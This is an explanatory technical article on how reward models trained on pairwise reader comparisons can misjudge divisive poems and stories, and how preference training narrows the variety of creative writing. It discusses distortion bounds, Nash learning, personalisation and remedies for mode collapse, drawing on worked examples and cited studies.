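Suppose every poem has a value between 0 and 1 to each reader. A divisive poem is worth 1.0 to 40% of readers and 0.2 to the other 60%, so its average value is 0.52. A safe poem is worth 0.45 to everyone. If all readers must get the same poem, the divisive one gives more enjoyment on average.

The readers' choices may point the other way. Let the chance that a reader picks poem 1 over poem 2 be

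σ(s(u₁ − u₂)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the poems to that reader, and s is the choice sharpness, or how reliably a reader picks the poem he or she values more. At s = 10, people who love the divisive poem pick it 99.6% of the time, and the others pick it 7.6% of the time. It therefore wins 0.4 × 0.996 + 0.6 × 0.076, or 44%, of its comparisons with the safe poem. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the safe poem 0.23 points higher.

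The divisive poem's admirers gain 0.55 from it, while the other readers lose only 0.25. But at this sharpness, both groups almost always choose the poem they prefer, so the comparison measures little more than how many readers prefer each one. If readers chose less consistently, their choices would reveal more about how strongly they feel.

| Choice sharpness s | Admirers who pick the divisive poem | Others who pick it | Its win rate |
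|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 44% | 52% |
| 5 | 94% | 22% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 8% | 44% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 40% |

When s is small, the logistic function is almost a straight line over this range, so a preference that is twice as strong shifts the vote about twice as far. When s is large, the curve flattens, and a stronger preference hardly changes the vote. In this example, the divisive poem falls behind once s passes about 5.7.

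Training then makes the mistake worse. If the reference model writes the two poems equally often, training with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 raises the safe poem's share to 90%. The average reward rises, but the average value to readers falls from 0.485 to 0.457. Checking only the reward model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the model predicted every vote correctly.

Sending everyone the safe poem yields an average of 0.45, and sending everyone the divisive poem yields 0.52, so measuring the average badly lowers the result by 0.07. Giving each reader the poem that suits them yields 0.67 (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.45), so sending everyone the same poem lowers it by a further 0.15. A better way of combining votes could recover the 0.07, but recovering the 0.15 requires knowing which poem suits which reader.

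### Why the scores follow the win rate

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the scores stop changing when the upward pushes from each text's wins cancel the downward pushes from its defeats. At that point, the average win rate that the scores predict for each text equals its actual win rate. A text with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so its predicted win rate is also higher. Ranking texts by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

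The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from all the texts, and a reward model that can give each text any score. A real reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and raising its score for one story also raises its scores for similar stories, so its scores follow win rates only roughly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features cannot produce the Borda ranking.

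Siththaranjan and colleagues give a second way to interpret the win rate. If readers never make mistakes, a text's win rate is the share of other texts that a reader likes less, averaged over all readers. Once a reader ranks a poem first, that reader loving it even more raises average enjoyment but not the win rate.

Ranking by win rate does no harm when texts are about equally divisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the win rate and the average put texts in the same order if readers' departures from the average vary independently and in the same way for every text. The two orders can differ when some texts split readers and others don't.

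The win rate also depends on which poems the two are compared against. The next table shows the win rates they would have at s = 10 against poems that have the same value to every reader.

| Value of the opponent | Divisive poem wins | Safe poem wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 1% |

If readers compared each of the two poems equally often with the other, with a bad poem worth 0.1, and with an excellent poem worth 0.9, the divisive poem would win 53% of its comparisons and the safe one 51%. The reward model would rank the divisive poem higher, even though it loses to the safe poem head to head. Against middling poems worth 0.4, the safe poem does much better than the divisive one. Drafts by one competent policy are likely to resemble these middling poems, so comparisons between them put a draft that some readers would love at a disadvantage. A builder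 can reduce this effect by including some very good and very bad texts, but these create the other problems of mismatched pairs.

### How much enjoyment the method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the first of the two losses with a ratio from voting theory called distortion. The ratio is the highest average value any single policy could give readers, divided by the average value the trained policy gives them. In the example, it is 0.52/0.45, or 1.16. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations of readers, given unlimited comparisons.

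They proved that if each reader makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

when there are many texts to choose from. Nash learning, an alternative to the usual reward model, achieves exactly this. For standard training without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion is at most the square of this figure, and for large s it is at least about s, or twice the figure for Nash learning.

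| Choice sharpness s | Chance of picking a text worth 0 over one worth 1 | Nash learning | Standard training, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

These are worst cases, in which the readers' tastes suit the method as badly as possible. Gölz and colleagues use a sharpness of s = 4.6 as an illustration and call the resulting 2.34 a reasonable guarantee. At that sharpness, the divisive poem wins 51% of its comparisons with the safe one, so standard training would correctly choose it and lose nothing. Nobody has measured s for readers of poetry.

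No method can do better because comparisons record which text a reader prefers and very little about how much. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population whose votes split evenly on every pair of poems. Suppose about 9% of readers value one poem at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value that poem at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. At s = 10, the first group almost always chooses its favorite, while the second group chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, and the two effects cancel out. Each reader values the other poems equally, so votes between those poems also split evenly. The first group's favorite is worth about 0.09 on average and each of the others about 0.018, so it is about five times as good, but no number of votes can show which poem it is.

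This argument assumes one comparison from each reader. If each reader judges several pairs, a builder can see that the same people choose the same poem every time. Standard training and Nash learning discard the link between a reader's choices, and Gölz and colleagues proved that the limit still applies to both methods. Builders therefore have another reason to record who made each comparison, and to ask each reader for dozens of choices rather than one or two.

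A limit on KL divergence can make the worst case for standard training far worse. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between one of the policy's two poems, A or B, and a classic. Of 1,000 readers, 999 value the classic at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The remaining reader values B at 1 and everything else at 0. At s = 10, B beats the classic in about 0.10% of comparisons and A in about 0.06%, because one reader's strong preference for B adds more wins than the other readers' slight preference for A. The reward model therefore scores B higher, though readers value A about 100 times as much on average. Without a limit, the policy would learn to write the classic, and the order of A and B wouldn't matter. With a strict limit, it can only shift between A and B, so it learns to write B.

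Gölz and colleagues proved that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with s, and that it has no upper limit under some ways of choosing pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the texts in the comparisons and the texts the reference model writes. It studies a version of standard training that caps extreme rewards. With no mismatch, this version's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a reason to collect comparisons between the reference model's own drafts. The guarantee is weaker for a builder who trains a reward model on Reddit stories and then uses it on a policy that writes quite differently.

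### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning compares texts in pairs instead of giving each one a score. It looks for a policy whose texts win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Here, each player chooses a policy, and readers compare the resulting texts. In practice, the policy often trains against itself, and a draft is rewarded for beating the policy's other drafts.

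Without a KL limit, the result is what voting theory calls a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among the texts. If one text beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes the texts. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. The winning margins are 20, 40 and 10 points. With three texts in a cycle, each text's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. No single text wins more than half its comparisons against this mixture.

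*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how its method differs from standard training with an example of five voters choosing a favourite colour. Two voters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Each voter compares all three pairs.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
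|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red has the highest win rate, although three of the five voters like blue best. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue wins by three votes to two. A maximal lottery picks blue in both cases.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 2, an open language model with two billion parameters, on 2,048 simulated comparisons drawn from such voters. With standard training the model answered red almost every time, and with a self-play method it answered blue. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, standard training settled on a single colour, green, while self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms the theory when the model has only three one-word answers to choose from, but it provides little evidence of how either method would handle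 stories.

Blue is also not clearly the better answer. If a first choice is worth 1 to a voter, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red is worth 0.7 on average and blue 0.6. A maximal lottery protects majorities, but majority preferences, like win rates, can fail to reflect how strongly people feel. For example, the safe poem beats the divisive poem by 56% to 44%, so Nash learning without a KL limit would always produce the safe poem, and readers would get 0.45, the same as under standard training. Nash learning's better guarantee is for the worst possible population of readers, so it doesn't ensure a better result for this one.

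Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend standard training on different grounds. They prove that when only one person judges each pair, as in most datasets, a text that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score from the reward model. But each win depends on one reader, and a different reader might have chosen the other text. The researchers also show that if several people judge each pair and the builder keeps only the majority verdict, the reward model ranks texts by how many opponents they beat (the Copeland rule). In the colour example, blue beats two opponents and red beats one, so blue comes first. Keeping only the verdicts instead of every vote can therefore change which text wins. Storing every vote is still safer, because the builder can work out the verdicts later but can't recover the votes from the verdicts.

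There is little evidence from creative writing. Jia and colleagues ran the closest test, using a training method that resembles self-play, but the test was too small to show an advantage over a scalar reward model and didn't examine how readers with different tastes fared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the work linking such methods to voting theory as still in preprint and not settled practice.

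### Giving each text a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a reward model that estimates how widely readers' opinions of a text vary. In one version, the network gives each text an average value m and a variance v, and the chance that text 1 beats text 2 is

Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁ + v₂)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A large variance pulls the prediction towards 50%.

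Such a model can detect a divisive text without knowing who made each choice. As the opponents improved from bad to excellent, the divisive poem's win rate fell from 84% to 29%, while the safe poem's fell from 97% to 1%. A text that sometimes loses to bad poems and sometimes beats excellent ones probably divides its readers. The method needs opponents of varied quality, and it doesn't work in the example where every pair splits the votes evenly.

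Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the model's training data did not record which criterion each labeller had used. They measured how much of the variation in value came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden differences between judgements. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the model's output reflected the conflict between the criteria. A builder could run the same check on a collection of story comparisons to see how much a single score leaves out.

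The range can also guide training. The team scored each chatbot answer near the bottom of its range, so answers that some labellers would strongly object to scored badly. With this method, another version of the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 13% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower.

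This caution would usually be a disadvantage in a reward model for poetry, because it penalises any poem that some readers dislike. Scoring near the top of the range would instead favour the divisive poem, whose most enthusiastic readers value it at 1.0. That suits a magazine that wants every reader to love something in each issue, but it would also reward a poem that delights 5% of readers and annoys the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test either approach on fiction or poetry.

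### Models for groups and individual readers

Only a system that gives different readers different texts can recover the larger loss in the poem example, the 0.15 lost by giving everyone the same one. If the system picks the right poem with probability q for each kind of reader, the average value is 0.30 + 0.37q. A system that is right 80% of the time averages 0.60, about halfway between the 0.52 from sending everyone the divisive poem and the 0.67 from perfect matching. It must be right more than about 60% of the time to do better than the divisive poem alone.

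*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that a builder defines in advance. The groups can overlap, so one reader might count both as a horror fan and as a professional editor. The method needs one comparison from each reader and trains a single policy that takes the reader's groups into account. The guarantee that Nash learning gives for the whole population then holds for every group at once. Where nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite text and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the loss shrinks towards zero. But if the groups are unrelated to taste, the worst case is no better than before.

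The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group has 1% of the readers, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as it would if the group had 10%. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison for each person. The best single choice for the worst-served group would have given it 28% more value than ordinary Nash learning did, but only 8% more than the new method did. Writing has far more than four options, and its reader groups are harder to define. A natural starting point would be the two clusters that Marco and colleagues found, one mainly of general readers and the other mainly of critics and writers.

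The most direct evidence on creative writing comes from *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, 2025), in which people described their reading habits and then chose between 100 pairs of short texts. A fine-tuned language model predicted personal preferences with 75.8% accuracy and collective ones with 67.7%. The eight-point gap suggests that individual tastes are steady enough to learn, though it doesn't precisely measure the gain from personalising because the two tasks differ. Readers' descriptions of their own tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices, so a builder would do better to observe what readers choose than to rely on a questionnaire.

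A much larger dataset from Microsoft shows a far smaller gain. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 players of six story games written by GPT-4o. At each turn, players usually picked one of four options for what should happen next. Nobody paid them, so they presumably chose what they wanted to read.

| Method of predicting the player's choice | Accuracy |
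|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% |
| GPT-5, given the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% |
| Model of each player's taste | 37.7% |

The model in the last row describes each player and each option with a few numbers and predicts a choice from how well they match. It did 1.3 points better than always predicting the most popular option, with a margin of error of about one point. Both methods would score 63% to 64% on pairs, by the rough conversion from four options to two.

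Players in the Microsoft games made about five choices each, which is very little data for learning someone's taste, while Chung collected 100 from each reader. The tasks also differed, and a player may want the hero to open the door for reasons that have little to do with taste in prose. The small gain from personalising in the games is therefore good evidence that it isn't worthwhile when each reader has made only a few choices, but only weak evidence that readers' tastes are alike.

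When each reader has made only a few choices, a builder can fit one model to all the readers' choices together. *The Reader is the Metric* described each reader by a set of weights on measured features of a story. A shared model can also learn the features themselves from everyone's choices, so a new reader's comparisons are needed only to estimate that reader's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) sets aside some of a reader's comparisons to infer that reader's preferences, then uses the resulting reward either for training or for choosing the best of n drafts. Choosing among drafts is the easier way to begin, because one policy can serve everyone and only the selection differs.

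*StoryLens* (2026) describes a system that rewrites passages for a particular reader. The researchers built preference profiles from real readers' reviews, trained a model to rate how well a rewrite matches a profile, and used that rating as the reward. The rewrite has to keep the main plot and stay consistent with earlier events. An advantage of profiles is that readers can inspect and correct them. But a review is partly a reader's own account of their taste, and Chung's results suggest that such accounts can be misleading, so the system should be tested by whether readers choose the version written for them.

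### The case for a widely liked text

Personalising helps less when readers largely agree, and on some things they do. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts and general readers disagreed about ordinary AI prose, but both liked it better after the model was fine-tuned on an author's books. In the Microsoft games, knowing the most popular option improved on guessing by 11 points, and knowing the player added about one more. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests general assistants rather than creative writing, found something similar. Reward models with no information about the user picked the answer that suited the user 70–75% of the time, because personal wishes overlap with general ones such as clarity. A judge given the user's criteria reached 98–99%, so the overlap was large but far from complete.

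The 78% accuracy that Fein and colleagues reached on Reddit stories is weaker evidence of shared taste than it seems, because voters can have a consistent majority preference even when they disagree a good deal with each other.

Ranking by win rate also has some merits. If every reader prefers one text to another, the preferred text always ranks higher. Win rates also limit the influence of enthusiasts, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as a possible advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. Averaging enjoyment does not limit their influence, and it requires a builder to decide that one reader's 1.0 means the same as another's. Gölz and colleagues handle this by putting everyone's values between 0 and 1, which is a reasonable convention, though no experiment can show that it is correct.

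There is also a reasonable case for the safe poem. Sending everyone the divisive poem raises the average by 0.07, but leaves 60% of readers with 0.2 instead of 0.45. Most people would probably accept a lower average to avoid that when choosing a poem for a wedding or a story for a whole class to discuss. The wedding guests all hear the same poem, so the 0.67 average can't be achieved there anyway.

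When people read alone, a builder can offer both poems and let each reader keep one, which gets most of the benefit without modelling anyone's taste. At s = 10 readers would sometimes keep the wrong one, but the average value would still be 0.66. Each reader has to look at two poems, and the builder has to offer two that differ in kind. The two drafts with the highest scores may not differ in this way, because both may be safe.

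## Preference for familiar writing and the loss of variety

A policy can write a good story for every prompt even if the stories are nearly identical. Researchers call this mode collapse, because the policy settles on the mode, the most common value in a distribution. For example, a reader may enjoy one story about a lighthouse keeper called Elara, but a magazine editor who receives a hundred of them can publish very few.

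In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured quality and variety separately. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with seven billion parameters whose developers publish a copy after every training stage. Each model wrote 16 texts per prompt, and the researchers estimated how many distinct texts these amounted to by comparing their meanings. On story prompts, the base model, trained only to predict text, wrote the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while the fully trained models wrote about 2.6. A language-model judge chose the fully trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no reward for creative writing, kept almost all the variety, but their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

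In the version that reasons before answering, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on these prompts, while the variety of meaning fell by 63%. The model phrased a few stories in many ways, so measuring only the wording would not have revealed the loss.

Lost variety also makes a reward model less useful, because the gain from choosing the best of 16 drafts is proportional to the spread in quality among them.

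### How a taste for familiar text narrows the policy

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the collapse to the people who make the comparisons. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to think better of text that is easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues use the term typicality bias for the resulting tendency to favour text that a language model finds probable, at equal quality. They write the learned reward as

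reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability),

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

new probability = (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β) / Z.

With no bias the exponent is 1, and two equally good texts keep the same relative probabilities as before training. With a positive α the exponent is larger than 1, and the more familiar text becomes more likely relative to the other. Suppose the reference model produces two equally good phrasings 60% and 40% of the time. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 6. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the sixth power gives 0.047 and 0.004, and dividing each by their total gives new probabilities of about 92% and 8%.

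| β | Exponent at α = 0.5 | More familiar phrasing | Less familiar phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 99% | 1% |

The reward model in this example has learned readers' choices perfectly, so collecting more comparisons from the same readers would not reduce the bias. The bias matters most when texts are about equally good, as many possible openings of a story are. A difference in quality can outweigh it. If the less familiar phrasing were better by 0.2 points, enough to win 55% of comparisons on quality alone, the policy would go back to choosing it 40% of the time.

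### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a large base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more probable than the other by one standard deviation of the usual difference had roughly a 59% chance of getting the higher rating.

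Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would count a preference for it as bias. The regression also did not control for length. A longer answer can look more predictable per token because its opening, which is harder to predict, makes up a smaller share of the average.

The estimate can't be put directly into the formula either, because the team fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of 200 tokens the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1 the exponent is then 1.03, and a 60–40 choice between two phrasings hardly changes. The bias would still have a large effect on differences that run through the whole text. If one 200-token story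 is more predictable than another by an average of 0.3 nats per token, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 5.5. On these figures, typicality bias should push a policy towards a conventional style overall much more than towards the likelier of two words in one sentence.

The bias also varies between datasets. Five base models gave the preferred text the higher probability in 52–56% of the human-labelled summary pairs from Stiennon and colleagues, and in 58–60% of the pairs in a dataset labelled by GPT-4.

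HelpSteer contains chatbot answers, so it is weak evidence about readers of fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* is more relevant because it uses people's ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories. Readers gave slightly higher ratings to stories that were more predictable to a language model. The correlations between unpredictability and rating were weak, and the strongest were for effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). Expert readers may even have the opposite bias, since the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment avoided prose that a detector recognised as AI writing. Such a bias would make α negative, so the exponent would fall below 1 and training would spread probability out. At α = −0.05 and β = 0.1, the 60–40 choice would become 55–45.

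### Which training stages narrow the writing

*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the September 2026 study in which trained judges failed a check on creativity, also tracked the writing of two open seven-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Both families were trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). OLMo-2 also had a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Seven saved models, one from each stage of each family, wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then ran each story through the other family's base model and recorded the surprise, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to each token.

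| Stage | Surprise, OLMo-2 stories | Surprise, Zephyr stories |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.915 nats per token | 2.105 nats per token |
| After imitation | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | – |

The largest drop in variety came with imitation, and DPO reversed a little of it. If a taste for familiar text in the preference data were the main cause, the largest drop should have come with DPO.

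DPO did apparently move OLMo-2 towards a style that was more familiar to the family's own final model, though no easier for an outside model to predict. The researchers measured each story's familiarity by subtracting the base model's surprise from the final model's, so lower values mean greater familiarity. For OLMo-2, the result was −0.12 nats per token for stories written after imitation and −0.57 for stories written after DPO.

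These figures describe how predictable each story is, but twenty stories can all be hard to predict word by word and still share a plot. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's outputs differ from one another, averaging over 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics to fiction. The Olmo 3 version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety during imitation and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. The version that answers directly lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages. DPO, the preference training stage, therefore accounted for about 6% of the total loss in the reasoning version and 35% in the direct one.

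Neither figure measures the effect of human readers' taste on a policy, because a GPT model chose the winners in some of the preference pairs. The direct version also started from the reasoning version's imitation stage, so its smaller loss of variety there is partly a recovery. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of narratives by Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) in which DPO caused the steepest drop, so the order can differ between model families.

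The imitation examples probably explain much of the difference. The reasoning version learned from 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models, while the direct version's examples came from more sources. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary imitation training, the models' own stories covered a wider range of topics when the examples did. Narrow examples can also make a model repeat specific details. Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data, as described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026).

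Training a model to imitate people doesn't have to make its responses less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured variety by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. Before fine-tuning on people's answers to three large social surveys, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough fine-tuning data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than people and others with less, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

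Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the model's matching rate and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, limits the gap to 10 percentage points. The guarantee is too weak to use for stories, because an error of 0.002 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 500 tokens, which raises the limit to 100 points. Skobelev and colleagues did not test fiction. They note that collecting more preference data does not remove the narrowing that preferences cause. With imitation, a builder can restore variety by finding more varied examples.

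The loss may be greater in larger models. Springer and colleagues compared published models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that stories from the base models became more varied as model size increased, while stories from the versions trained to follow instructions became less varied. A builder can find where a policy loses variety by saving a copy after each training stage, having every copy write 16 stories for the same prompts, and comparing the plots.

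### Whether trained judges prefer predictable stories

A language model that has learned to write conventionally might also reward conventional writing when it acts as a judge. Training a policy against that judge would then narrow the policy further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested for this preference by having every saved model judge 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. It showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the judge's choice moved towards the more predictable story, with length held constant.

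Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point over its base model's. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from two training stages, so a preference for less predictable stories would be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from an earlier stage.

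The check on creativity paired each story with the same words in random order. When asked which was more creative, the two base models chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time. OLMo-2's trained versions chose it only 47–48% of the time, mostly because they gave the same letter whichever text came first. After imitation training, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that it responded to "creative" as if it meant "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. When asked which text was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. The test needs no human readers, so it is worth running before training when the goal is to reward creativity.

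Seven-billion-parameter models are small, and current judges may interpret the question better. The study also tested only whether training adds a preference for predictable text, and a judge could have that preference before the training. OLMo-2's base model already had a slight preference for the predictable stories.

Finished models can favour AI writing, as the language-model judge did in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. People rated the human and AI stories about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5, but the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. Such a judge is also useless for training, because it doesn't distinguish between AI stories. The judge tended to give lower ratings for originality and novelty to text that was harder for it to predict, and its ratings of how surprising the human stories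 were had almost no relation to readers' ratings. These correlations may partly reflect a general preference for AI prose, which is compatible with the small changes in OLMo-2 and Zephyr.

### Getting more variety from a finished model

The simplest remedy for lost variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why this often fails. In the 14 models they studied, suitable next tokens were mixed with unsuitable ones far down the ranking, so a higher temperature makes both more likely. Cutting off the bottom of the ranking removes suitable tokens too. The risk of a bad choice also accumulates over a text. If each of 100 choices has a 1% chance of spoiling a story, 37% of stories will be unspoiled, but at 3% only 5% will be.

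The Zephyr researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories much less predictable. The two researchers scored four pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which. The ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5, and the high-temperature ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the story that scored 2, a river on a map turned out not to have existed for centuries. They also judged the ordinary story more creative in all four pairs. The test was very small, but it shows why low predictability is a poor measure of originality.

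Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt. A collapsed model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same one each time, such as "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" With verbalized sampling, the builder instead asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The most probable reply to that request is a list of different jokes, so even a model that always gives its most probable reply has to vary them. The method needs no training and works with models whose parameters the builder can't see.

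Zhang and colleagues tested it with nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The variety score in the table is 100 minus the average percentage similarity between texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated quality out of 100.

| Request | Poems: variety | Poems: quality | Stories: variety | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| Five texts | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 |
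| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five texts with probabilities | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 |

The basic version lowered quality by about 1 point for poems and 3 for stories, and simply asking for five texts reduced it by nearly as much. The change varied by model, with GPT-4.1's stories falling from 59.7 to 54.5 and o3's rising slightly. Since a language model scored the quality, these figures may not match what readers would notice.

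People did judge the variety, rating the difference between the texts in each pair on a scale of 1 to 4. Poems scored 1.90 with separate requests, 2.07 with a plain list and 2.39 with a list that included probabilities. Jokes scored 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the plain list accounted for nearly all of the increase. For a builder, the plain list is worth trying first. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also got the most varied answers by asking for all of them in one prompt. They found that different models did best on different prompts, so dividing the requests among several models is another option.

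Asking a model for a single unusual text may not work. When the Zephyr researchers asked the model for a story that it would give a probability below 10%, the results were no less predictable than ordinary stories. They were melodramatic, with apocalypses and hidden rooms.

Some repetition appears only across many requests, as the goblins in ChatGPT did, and a method that handles each request separately can't remove it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the most common names made the models repeat other names, and more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registries. A better method had the model write each story with blanks for the names, then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. A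 program counted the names already used and favoured sets with rarer ones. The chance that two characters had the same name fell to 0.4%, and the share of registered names stayed close to its original level. The method needs extra calls to the model for each story, and it doesn't reduce the repetition of plots.

### Changing what the policy learns

A developer who controls a model's training can use it to reward variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, favours a rare text from among the good ones as the winner in each training pair, instead of always choosing the text with the highest score.

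Best-of-n arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much quality a builder loses by favoring unusual drafts. Suppose the policy writes 16 drafts, and the builder picks the most unusual of the four with the highest scores. If being unusual is unrelated to the score, the chosen draft will on average score 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the top draft. With a reward model that is 60% accurate, the expected advantage in quality falls from 0.55 to 0.37 standard deviations. At 78% accuracy, it falls from 1.36 to 0.92. The less accurate the reward model is, the less the builder loses by passing over its first choice. These figures are for the training examples, and the trained policy may lose more or less.

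Chung and colleagues (2025) keep the pairs and give unusual texts more weight in the training objective. Suppose a prompt has ten good stories, nine about lighthouses and one about a tax office. One simple scheme weights each story by the share of the other nine that have a different subject, which is 1/9 for each lighthouse story and 1 for the tax office story. The nine lighthouse stories together weigh as much as the tax office story, so training pushes the policy equally toward both subjects. The risk is that an unusual story that won by luck also counts nine times as much.

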